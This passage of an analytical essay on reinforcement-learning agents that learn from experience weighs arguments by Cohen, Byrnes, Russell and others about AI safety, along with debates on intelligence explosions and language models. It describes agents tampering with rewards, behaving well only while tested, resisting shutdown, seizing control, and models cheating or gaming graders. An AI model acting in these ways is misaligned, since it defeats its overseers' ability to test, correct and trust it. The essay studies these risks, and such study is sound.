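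4. Experiments are cheap. They aren't for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, which would have little time left to enjoy what it learned.
5. Some series of actions available to the agent would let it take control. One of Cohen's interviewers pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. An agent that can only show text to one person in a sealed room might have no such actions.
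6. An advanced agent beats a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible. Other AIs might defend people, though. Cohen replies that the strong agent could offer any RL-trained guard maximum reward for ever if it just stood aside, and that people couldn't match the offer.

The reply about guards counts against Sutton's hope that many AIs would restrain one another. But it applies only if the guards want reward above all else, because guards that valued people for their own sake would refuse the offer. Cohen's fear is therefore a reason to give AIs the overlapping values that Millidge recommends.

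Turner, who argued that an agent need not come to pursue reward, would object to this whole argument. Cohen answers by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't do well unless it treats something it observes, perhaps the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can then tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone describes it as wanting reward. I find this convincing for an agent that has to keep learning new goals, but less so for one like Turner's tidying robot, whose goals settled during training.

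Cohen also answers Turner's comparison with evolution, which failed to make most people want as many descendants as possible. Evolution can test a trait only on real people in the real world, and it hasn't had long to adapt anyone to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a world model could simulate sperm banks in advance and train the agent to take advantage of them. Silver and Sutton want their agents to have world models, so evolution's failure offers little reassurance about those agents.

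Cohen told Hear This Idea that agents this capable might plausibly take another 80 years, though he didn't think this was particularly likely. He also doubted that a milder version of the argument holds for weaker agents. An agent that can't take over would be switched off if it did anything that looked bad, so its best strategy would be to behave well. The theory therefore predicts good behaviour from weaker agents, and such behaviour is little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

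### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Hadfield, turned this argument into a proposal for governments in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They apply it to long-term planning agents, which prefer the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long time. An example is a health assistant that pursues someone's fitness for years. If people give a very capable agent the objective of maximizing reward and then at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to stop them from interfering.

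Ordinary safety testing might not reveal this. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous because the agent might take it. If the chance is fake, an agent that sees through the trick has every reason to behave until the test is over. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy's podcast that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the trick works, and none would apply to the first agent clever enough to spot it.

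Cohen and his co-authors want governments to forbid developers from building long-term planners above a certain level of ability and to control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe. Sutton presumably has rules like these in mind when he compares limits on computing power to restrictions on speech. In 2024, when models were far less capable than they are now, Cohen's group didn't believe that any existing AI could threaten human existence, and they thought it very hard to predict when one would be able to, according to the press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems*.

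Cohen may be too pessimistic about tests. The experiment that planted different beliefs about the grader in two copies of o3 found something that a simple trap might have missed. But it relied on invented documents, which an agent that had learned nothing from human text would not understand.

### Trying to correct the reward

Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent learns from experience, and might find the agent harder to interpret. But they also expect it to be more aware of its surroundings. Because it keeps learning, it could adjust to a pandemic or a hardware fault, while a fixed system can carry on as before. It could also notice that its behaviour worries or distresses people, and change that behaviour.

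An agent can recognize distress without caring about it, though. Good con artists, for example, are very aware of how other people feel. The agent could use this awareness to help people or to stop them from complaining, and its reward will affect which it does.

Silver and Sutton would therefore also let people correct the reward. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that adjusting the mix of signals in the reward doesn't help if every available mix is dangerous. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could threaten to kill the user unless they exercised, drug them to sleep, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. If user feedback is part of the reward,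 the agent can force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes calls a scheme that chooses among a hundred such signals "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His examples assume an agent powerful enough to get away with this. A weaker one would find honest coaching much easier, so the scheme might work well for years before it failed.

Byrnes thinks this delay is itself dangerous. Today, RL researchers train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change the reward and try again. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, for example, learned to score points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race, and the remedy was to change the rewards or the course. This works until an agent can anticipate its programmers' interventions and plan around them, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Any early warnings would look like ordinary bugs, so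 developers would fix them and feel reassured. Meanwhile, the products would keep improving and making money.

### Why Byrnes expects callous agents

Byrnes expects the kind of AI that Silver and Sutton describe to be like a sociopath by default. His argument depends on how watching people leads a learner to want things.

If you see Ahmed standing in a queue and a few minutes later he gets an ice cream, you learn something about Ahmed and queues, but you will join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Most people feel some pull to copy others, particularly people they admire, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that more than 95% of humans have. A learner without those drives could watch many acts of kindness and learn only how kind people behave, which it could use to seem kind.

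Language models avoid this difficulty in a way that Byrnes finds almost magical. In pretraining, a model that sees the letter "a" come next in a text becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place, so observation turns directly into behaviour without any desire to imitate people. When a chatbot seems nice, Byrnes therefore takes that as some real evidence that it is, because the niceness came from people. He makes an exception for behaviour that comes from RL aimed at performance, where he saw a small but growing amount of sociopathic behaviour in 2025.

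In the comments on his essay, Byrnes says that an AI could be callous because it is calculating its reward, or because callousness simply seems to it the right way to be, and that the result would be the same. He also distinguishes a language model with "a bit of RL sprinkled on top" from the agents Silver and Sutton want, which would get almost all their tendencies from RL. His sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, predicts that failures of this sort will come "roaring back" because programmers write reward functions in code and not in English.

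The point about code is weaker than the rest. Silver and Sutton's reward would come from a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user as input, and that network could be a language model that understands English. Byrnes would answer that the agent could then look for things to say that would fool the network. He is probably right, but a network that understands what people mean is harder to fool than a step counter.

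Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Human brains also learn from reward, and they produce people who care about one another, so some reward function can evidently do this. He has been trying to work out how that part of the brain's reward system operates, but says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan yet. People could easily take possessions from their pets and their frail, retired parents, but mostly don't want to, because they like having those pets and parents around. Byrnes would like AIs to feel the same way about humans.

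This also explains Byrnes's main complaint about Sutton. He thinks Sutton sees only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it for ever under a global dictatorship, and overlooks a third, trying to build AI that cares about people. Byrnes considers Sutton mistaken but doesn't accuse him of wanting everyone to die.

### How far imitation protects people

Cohen shares Byrnes's preference for systems that copy people. He has proposed several ways of making RL safer, but he told Hear This Idea that he would be happiest if nobody used any of them and developers stuck to imitation. He argues that no human has ever taken over the world, so an AI that did so would be predicting human behaviour very badly. The imitator might need superhuman understanding to predict people well, but it would use that understanding to do what an ordinary person would do.

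Stuart Russell, who has worked with Cohen, takes a darker view of imitation in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* He agrees that telling a machine to optimize a fixed objective is a mistake. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine told to prevent climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. But he thinks things have got worse since developers turned to language models, which have no fixed objective and learn to imitate humans.

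People have goals, and the simplest way to imitate something with goals may be to acquire similar ones. Russell expects language models to pursue those goals for themselves. A machine that learns from politicians' speeches might end up trying to win elections, when we would want it to help voters choose. He points to chatbots that tried to persuade people to marry them, a normal human goal that is very odd in a machine.

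Russell's example shows that a model can act out a human goal, but not that the goal lasts beyond the conversation. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people who want incompatible things, so the same model may act out a different goal in another conversation. His worry becomes more serious when developers use RL to make a model pursue one goal consistently, because the model has already learned how ambitious people get what they want.

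Russell's answer is to make machines uncertain about what people want. In what he calls an assistance game, the machine has to act in people's interests without knowing exactly what those are. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value the clear-out at +10 and a 40% chance of −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will stop the robot in the bad cases. The robot therefore does better if its owner can switch it off.

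The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of its owner's wishes, and it depends on the owner making sensible decisions. Cohen adds that a machine that learns what people want by watching them could fail the way the box-and-camera agent does. It might conclude that people act in order to have human-like actions recorded on its machine, and take control of the recording, though he thinks a machine might be somewhat less likely to believe this. Russell himself says that assistance games aren't ready to replace chatbots. Researchers have got them working in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant works out what a player is building and helps.

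In the same talk, he compares today's AI industry to an imaginary aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred ever larger birds. When regulators asked for proof that the birds were safe, the breeders couldn't give it, because the birds kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea. He is mocking language models, but an RL agent that learned everything for itself would be at least as hard to certify, because we would know even less about what it had learned.

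### What happens when RL is added to imitation

Almost every current chatbot combines imitation with RL. Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024, and thought their strength came from imitation because their RL was still rather poor. Developers have since relied on RL far more, so it matters whether what chatbots learn by imitating people can restrain what they learn through RL.

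When developers train a language model further with reinforcement learning, they commonly penalize it for drifting away from the version that only imitates people. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence, in bits, an observer would expect to gather that the new model wrote a text and not the old one. If the new model always does something that the old one would do one time in 1,024, the drift is 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The penalty is therefore large when the new model often does things the old one rarely did.

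In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell (2024) show how an agent penalised for straying from an imitator of humans could still do things humans wouldn't. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen, and gives more weight to shorter ones, as AIXI does. For any program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that does exactly the same until some new event happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The imitator's past data can't rule out the longer program, because the event hasn't happened yet.

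If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the original's weight. That fraction is tiny, but it means the penalty for switching to the reward-seeking behaviour is at most about 1,000 bits, incurred once. If developers allow a drift of one hundredth of a bit per word, added up over the agent's whole working life, the allowance reaches 1,000 bits after 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. That is enough to cover the penalty.

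The limit on the penalty does not depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has studied. More data can only make the simplest new event harder to describe, and Cohen and his co-authors prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions no matter how many miles their makers record.

This is a theorem about an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and an agent can't save up much drift in a short conversation. Sutton's agents would have one unbroken stream of experience, which is closer to the case the theorem describes. The researchers also used RL to train a real language model, Mixtral, and found that it exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a safer base, they suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure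 what a person would do, but nobody has a practical version yet.

### Evidence from training

An earlier experiment measured how this kind of training gradually goes wrong. Gao and colleagues (2023), whose study Cohen and colleagues call the closest to their own, designed a "real" reward and a simpler stand-in that agreed closely with it on the sort of thing the original model did. They then trained the model on the stand-in and used KL divergence to measure how far it had moved. Real reward roughly followed an upside-down U. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the gain in real reward is 6d − d², where d is the amount of training pressure, the gain peaks at 9 when d is 3 and falls to zero when d is 6. Beyond that, the model does worse than it did before RL began, although its score on the stand-in may still look good.

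The stand-in was reliable only for behaviour similar to the original model's. Developers of a language model can at least keep its behaviour close to the original's and stop training early. An agent that learns without human data has no such original to stay close to, so its designers would have to trust the reward whatever the agent does.

One remedy is to make the agent care only about the near future. Byrnes accepts that rewarding an AI fitness coach only for the next hour might remove its motive for seizing power. But it would also remove the coach's ability to plan over months, which Silver and Sutton want it to have. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind were studying a technique of this kind, called MONA, and that their paper treated effective strategies people don't understand as something to avoid. For Silver and Sutton, such strategies, like AlphaGo's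 move 37, are the main attraction. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and regretfully concludes that powerful AI probably needs long-term goals.

Byrnes underestimated how persistent dishonesty would be in language models. In April 2025 he attributed o3's dishonesty to a minor training fault that the big companies would fix very soon without new ideas. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat still copied it. But one of Vaid's models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, so Byrnes was at least right that ordinary training can do much to prevent cheating. If he is also right that cheating comes mainly from RL, an agent trained almost entirely by RL should cheat more. The o3 snapshots also suggest that RL is the cause, because they attended more to what their grader rewarded as training went on.

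### A safeguard or a source of faults

Models also learn things from human text that we might prefer they didn't, including propaganda, fraud, instructions for weapons, and the stories about reward-seeking AIs that made Turner revise his view. Silver and Sutton add that human text contains mistaken ideas about the world that a model may never unlearn. A superlearner like the one Silver is planning would start with none of this, and at first it would know too little to be dangerous.

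But the dangers that Cohen and Byrnes describe don't come from human text. An agent can discover that being switched off ends its reward without reading stories about power, and it can learn to hold paper in front of its camera by knowing only about paper and cameras. Removing human data takes away some bad examples but leaves these incentives in place. It also takes away habits of decency that the agent would otherwise have copied without needing a reason. On balance, I think removing human data takes away more protection than danger.

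The loss would be smaller if people could give such an agent some equivalent of a conscience through its reward. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, though people are part of that experience. The comparison is hopeful because most dogs raised with people become fond of them, but people have bred dogs for thousands of years to be like that. A wolf cub raised in the same house doesn't turn into a dog. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of that breeding for RL agents, and Byrnes is one of the few people trying to find out what it would involve.

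## Whether real-world time limits would slow runaway AI

Near the end of their paper, Silver and Sutton suggest that the need for physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on how quickly AI improves itself. An agent that learns from physical experience has to act and then wait to see what its action does. AI can help to design a drug, for example, but testing it in patients still takes time. A slower pace would matter if nobody yet knows how to build an agent that learns from experience and also cares about people, because people would have more time to find out.

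They put the point cautiously, and shortly before it they predict that agents running their own experiments will produce new materials and drugs at an unprecedented pace. Both claims can be true, since science could move much faster than ever and still have a speed limit. But a high limit wouldn't be very reassuring, and a limit on drug development might not apply to AI development.

### How waiting limits a runaway

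Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, say that recursive self-improvement begins when AI systems can improve themselves without human intervention. That process could be steady, but it becomes a runaway, or intelligence explosion, if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, connects the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good and describes an AI that becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes a certain level of ability.

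Suppose a laboratory takes ten months to turn one AI into a better one, and two of those months (20%) are waiting that nobody can avoid. If AI does the other eight months of work in no time, the cycle takes two months, so research runs 10/2 = 5 times as fast. Extra speed at the work can't push it past five. More generally,

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

where w is the share of the time that goes on waiting and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. With w = 0.2, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole cycle 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times faster makes the cycle only 4.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

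If each new AI does the work in half the time the last one took, then without any waiting the cycles would take 8, 4, 2, 1 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into 16 months. With two months of waiting in each, they would take 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 months and so on, settling at about six cycles a year. Progress would then be rapid but steady instead of explosive.

Progress at that pace would still be hard to live with, because ten years of change would happen in two. The limit also depends entirely on the 20%, which is an invented figure. If waiting takes up 5% of the cycle, the limit is 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times.

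### Running experiments side by side

A company with thousands of AI agents can run many experiments at once, which saves a lot of time when the experiments don't depend on one another. If a laboratory has 100 unrelated drug candidates and each takes two weeks to test, testing them one at a time takes almost four years, while testing them all at once takes two weeks.

Running tests together helps less when the choice of each test depends on the result of the last. Suppose a researcher wants the highest safe dose out of 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows whether one dose is safe. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes ten rounds of one test. With 31 tests at a time it takes two rounds, and with 999 it takes one. Using two rounds of 31 therefore avoids eight rounds of waiting but requires 62 tests instead of 10. This works only because the researcher knows all the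 possible answers beforehand. If the first result raises a question that nobody had thought of, the second experiment can't start early, however many laboratories are available.

The same is true of experiments on computers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), whose *TasteVal* tests how well AI models choose experiments, point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster of chips allows only more experiments in each round.

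Some individual experiments also take a long time no matter how many people work on them. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in its final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Enrolling more patients can show sooner whether a drug works, but not whether it has a side effect that takes three years to appear.

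### Experience in a simulator

Agents don't have to get their experience from the physical world. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported how long AlphaZero trained for three board games:

| Game | Training time | Games played against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million |
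| Go | 34 hours | 21 million |

A person who played eight one-hour games of chess every day would need about 15,000 years to play 44 million. AlphaZero did it in nine hours by using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate games side by side, with each move taking about 40 milliseconds. It also adjusted its network 700,000 times in those nine hours. If each adjustment had needed a one-day laboratory test, training would have taken about 1,900 years. The final version of *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives a longer training time for Go, but it is still only 13 days.

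AlphaZero could learn from simulated games because its programmers gave it the exact rules of chess, so a simulated game was as informative as a real one. Nobody has such rules for the human body. A simulated patient reacts to a drug as its programmers think a real patient would. If they are wrong, even the equivalent of 15,000 years of practice will only reinforce the agent's mistake.

Silver's new company is trying to scale up learning in simulation, in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". If the company succeeds, Silver will have removed much of the real-world delay that he and Sutton listed as a safety benefit. Huang and Lin also imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulator, it could derive only the laws its builders had put there, and it would have to run real-world experiments to find out whether they were correct. Real-world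 time limits would therefore slow the agent only when it began to use its abilities outside the simulator, after it had already acquired most of them.

An agent can fit Silver and Sutton's definition of learning from experience without waiting for physical tests. For example, one of the grounded rewards their paper proposes, for discovering stronger materials, comes from a materials simulator.

### Copies that share what they learn

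Agents could also learn in less time by dividing the learning among themselves. Every child has to learn about the world from scratch, but Sutton told Patel that people could hope to teach an AI once and then copy it as the starting point for the next. He called this a huge saving, much more important than trying to learn from people. He also expects running copies to share what they learn.

If 1,000 copies of a health assistant each spend a month with a different user and pool the results, they gain about 83 years of experience in a month. But none of them has seen what happens to a user after the first month. The copies can learn a lot about what upsets people this way, but almost nothing about whether a diet prevents heart disease.

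Sutton doubts that copies of an agent could easily pool what they learn. Besides the danger that a returning copy could corrupt the original, he asked whether a copy that had learned something very new might have changed too much to rejoin it. His big world hypothesis also implies that much of what an agent learns is about its own part of the world, so learning one user's sleeping habits won't help another user's assistant much.

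Real-world time limits therefore slow copies of an agent less than a single agent, especially in work made up of many short, similar tasks. The limits stop working altogether once one copy has learned something dangerous, because the others can gain the same ability by copying its weights.

### AI research needs few physical experiments

A more basic weakness of the drug example is that learning about a drug from a trial doesn't make an AI any cleverer. To improve itself, an AI mainly has to write software and test it on chips.

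Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research is unusually easy to speed up, partly because researchers can measure progress entirely on a computer. For example, they can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it solves. They also need little outside expertise. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, neither of which requires consulting doctors or engineers.

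Patel imagines AI compressing the progress between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6 models into one year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that would be about six times the recent pace. Under the formula, such a speedup is possible only if waiting takes up less than a sixth of the work.

Many AI agents can make fast progress together in mathematics, where they hardly need to wait for real-world results. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That is roughly a century of work for one agent. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, discussed with Brown what such progress implies for automated AI research. Mathematics is only partly comparable to AI research, because a computer can check a proof in full, while researchers have to train a model to find out whether it is better, and its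 test scores may still mislead them.

Cindy Wu raised that last problem with Patel. She argued that choosing a measure is most of the work, because researchers have to turn vague aims into tests that AI can't game, and mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel replied that general improvements show up on many measures at once. That answer works fairly well for abilities such as reasoning, but less well for honesty or good judgement over several years, which nobody can score quickly.

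### Fewer experiments, better chosen

The speed-up formula assumes that AI needs as many rounds of experiments as people do. If AI chooses better experiments, it needs fewer rounds and less waiting. In the ten-month example, halving the waiting from two months to one raises the maximum speed-up from five times to ten.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill directly. They gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data, with 40 hours of computing time on one chip for each attempt. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every attempt, ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task from 24 human experts they recruited.

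Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same result, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Better thinking also replaced some experimenting. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that gain is uncertain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Recent models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. An AI doesn't have to wait for results it can predict, but it still has to run the experiments it can't predict, which would teach it the most.

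Other results from the same work suggest slower progress. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks were also convenient, since scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be certain. None of the 540 official AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence of a human advantage, but it suggests that the models have so far improved mostly by tuning and combining known methods.

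### Would computing power stop a software explosion?

Computing also depends on the physical world, since it needs chips, factories and power stations. An AI that could write any program instantly would still have to wait for a chip to run it. In a second form of the natural-brake argument, therefore, a shortage of computing power limits self-improvement even though AI research needs no clinics.

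People who expect a "software-only singularity" think AI could get around real-world time limits by using its chips better. As Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), computing power and real data would stay roughly fixed, but better AIs would use them far more efficiently to improve AI, and this loop would continue through many factors of ten before it stopped. The result might be ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace, so unavoidable waiting would have to take up less than 5% of the time the work normally takes.

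Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear quickly. An agent that learns as much from one example as today's agents learn from a thousand would spend far less time waiting for real-world data.

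Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A chapter of Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so his timeline seems to have shortened, though artificial general intelligence and full automation may be different milestones. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Patel reports that the two agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

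Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. For AI progress to sustain itself in that model, each extra point on an index of general AI ability has to raise research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect at about 9%, without counting any improvement in the choice of experiments. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, better choices raise the amount of research done with each unit of experimental computing power by about 16% per point, which could be enough to close the gap.

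Whether AI progress could sustain itself depends on who does the research. If AI runs the whole laboratory, progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, it sustains itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than roughly 30% of the budget. Relying on human researchers would also slow progress, but a company could remove that limit by replacing them.

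Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo helped to build. With Kokotajlo's settings, better research judgement alone set off a runaway in 51% of simulations, and their estimate raised this to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that models get better at choosing worthwhile problems just as quickly. Erdil's caution seems reasonable, since these assumptions extend a result from single-chip tasks to research that uses enormous clusters. But a 10–20% chance within three years is too high for anyone to rely on real-world time limits to slow a runaway.

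### Which dangers the brake slows

Real-world time limits do most to slow dangers that depend on new knowledge of the physical world. An AI that wanted an untried weapon or an army of robots would have to build and test prototypes. This would take time, and people might notice the laboratories and factories. The AI successors Sutton envisions would face similar delays before they could run an economy without human labour.

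Real-world time limits do much less about dangers that operate through computers and people. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Such a system could break into other computers, persuade officials or hide its goals without waiting for a physical experiment. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require runaway AI, because companies can hand decisions to AI at an ordinary pace. Smith suspects that the intelligence explosion is the wrong frame for arguing about AI safety.

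Language models also avoid much of the wait for experimental results, because the text they learn from contains the results of centuries of human experiments. Real-world time limits would most slow an agent that learned everything for itself in the physical world, as Sutton would like. That is a point in favour of his approach, but Silver's superlearner would lose most of this advantage by training in simulation.

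Slow feedback can also make things worse. If Silver and Sutton's carbon dioxide agent took a measure whose harm appeared only after ten years, it could keep repeating the measure until then. Slow feedback delays safety research too. Finding out whether an agent stays trustworthy for a year takes a year, and a laboratory with a two-month development cycle would have built six newer agents by then.

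## The claim that language models are a dead end, and the record since

Sutton thinks language models can't turn into the kind of agents he wants. If he is right, the companies that build chatbots will have to start again, and such agents, which worry Barto and Cohen, are probably further off. Otherwise, these agents could grow out of products that people already use.

### What Sutton and Silver claimed

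The words "dead end" come from the title of Patel's September 2025 interview. In the conversation itself, Sutton said that language models were "starting in the wrong place", and he gave four main reasons:

- They have no goal. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next word doesn't count, because the prediction has no effect on the text.
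- They make no prediction that the world can correct. A chatbot that says something to a user has no expectation about the reply, so no reply can surprise it.
- They don't learn while people use them.
- Researchers who start from human knowledge and plan to add more scalable learning later always end up losing to those who rely on scalable learning.

He had been harsher that June in Singapore, where he predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world", according to NUS. In 2026 he was more generous, telling Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing scientific breakthrough because nobody had expected neural networks to handle language so well. He put skilful language use at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" and complained only that people treat it as the whole. But his technical criticism hasn't changed. The Chinese business news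 service Yicai reported that in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 he called current AI very useful, then repeated that language models lack goals and can't check facts for themselves.

The figure of a quarter can't be right or wrong, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Sutton's four reasons are easier to test.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, from April 2025, makes a milder claim. Silver and Sutton wrote that imitating humans "in isolation" probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They thought the useful human data in mathematics, coding and science was running out, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. But they also wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation for the new era, and that the change might have begun in language models. Someone who trains a language model further with RL can agree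 with all of this. Silver's talk in Heidelberg that September, as reported by Physics World, fits the milder claim too. He said that giving an AI what humans already know doesn't answer the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's claim about human knowledge comes from his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. He says this is satisfying and helps for a while, but in the long run general methods that improve with more computing power work much better. His examples include chess, where the program that beat Kasparov relied on searching huge numbers of moves, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained linguists' knowledge of words and sounds.

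Researchers at the companies that build language models came to treat the essay almost as scripture. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), who helped found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, describes researchers asking whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically as computing power grows. He says they assumed that language models were, and he was amused to find that Sutton wasn't so sure.

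Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models illustrate both sides of the bitter lesson. They turned enormous computing power into ability by absorbing the internet. But the internet is finite, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. He admitted to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. He said he was only guessing why it always has been, but suggested that people get locked into the approach and stop looking for a better one.

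The lesson is an observation about 70 years of research, and Sutton told Patel that it needn't hold for the next 70. It also doesn't show when one approach will overtake another, and an approach that eventually loses can lead for long enough to matter. Chess programs that judged positions by handwritten rules were still the strongest in the world until AlphaZero in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

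AI companies have tried to get round the shortage of human text by having models write artificial training data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake", because a program that generates data describes a tiny world and gets it wrong. Javed asked who would decide which artificial data is any good, and what would happen if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what the data should look like, whereas the drone could learn by flying about.

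Javed's question is good, but it is losing force. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that Anthropic reported its Claude models were leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel also finds that better data, some of it artificial, has improved pretraining more than better network designs have, which is hard to reconcile with calling artificial data a big mistake.

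### Patel's reply

A week after the interview, Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, restated Sutton's case more clearly than Sutton had. Most of the computing power used for a language model is spent running it, and the model learns nothing while it runs. A model trained on everything written up to 1900 probably couldn't come up with relativity. Patel accepted these points and agreed that a better kind of AI would eventually replace language models, but he disagreed with Sutton about whether language models help people build it.

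Patel thinks imitation and reinforcement learning differ only in degree. He compares predicting the next word to RL with an episode one word long, in which the model guesses and is rewarded according to how good the guess was. Sutton objects that this reward measures only how well the guess matches what a person happened to write. Patel granted that, but said the more useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real results afterwards. His evidence was that companies had added RL to models trained on human text and got systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and wrote working applications. Nobody knew how to do that with RL from scratch.

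A language model that began by choosing words at random would practically never hit on a correct proof, so it would never get a reward to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible answers just ten words long. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics might be right one time in a hundred, and would get its first reward after about a hundred attempts. AlphaZero could learn even from its worst early games, because a game in which both players choose moves at random still ends, usually with a winner.

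Patel borrowed a comparison from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had likened training text to fossil fuels. Coal and oil will run out, Patel argued, but people couldn't have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. In the same way, AlphaGo started from human games and still beat every human, though AlphaZero later did better without those games.

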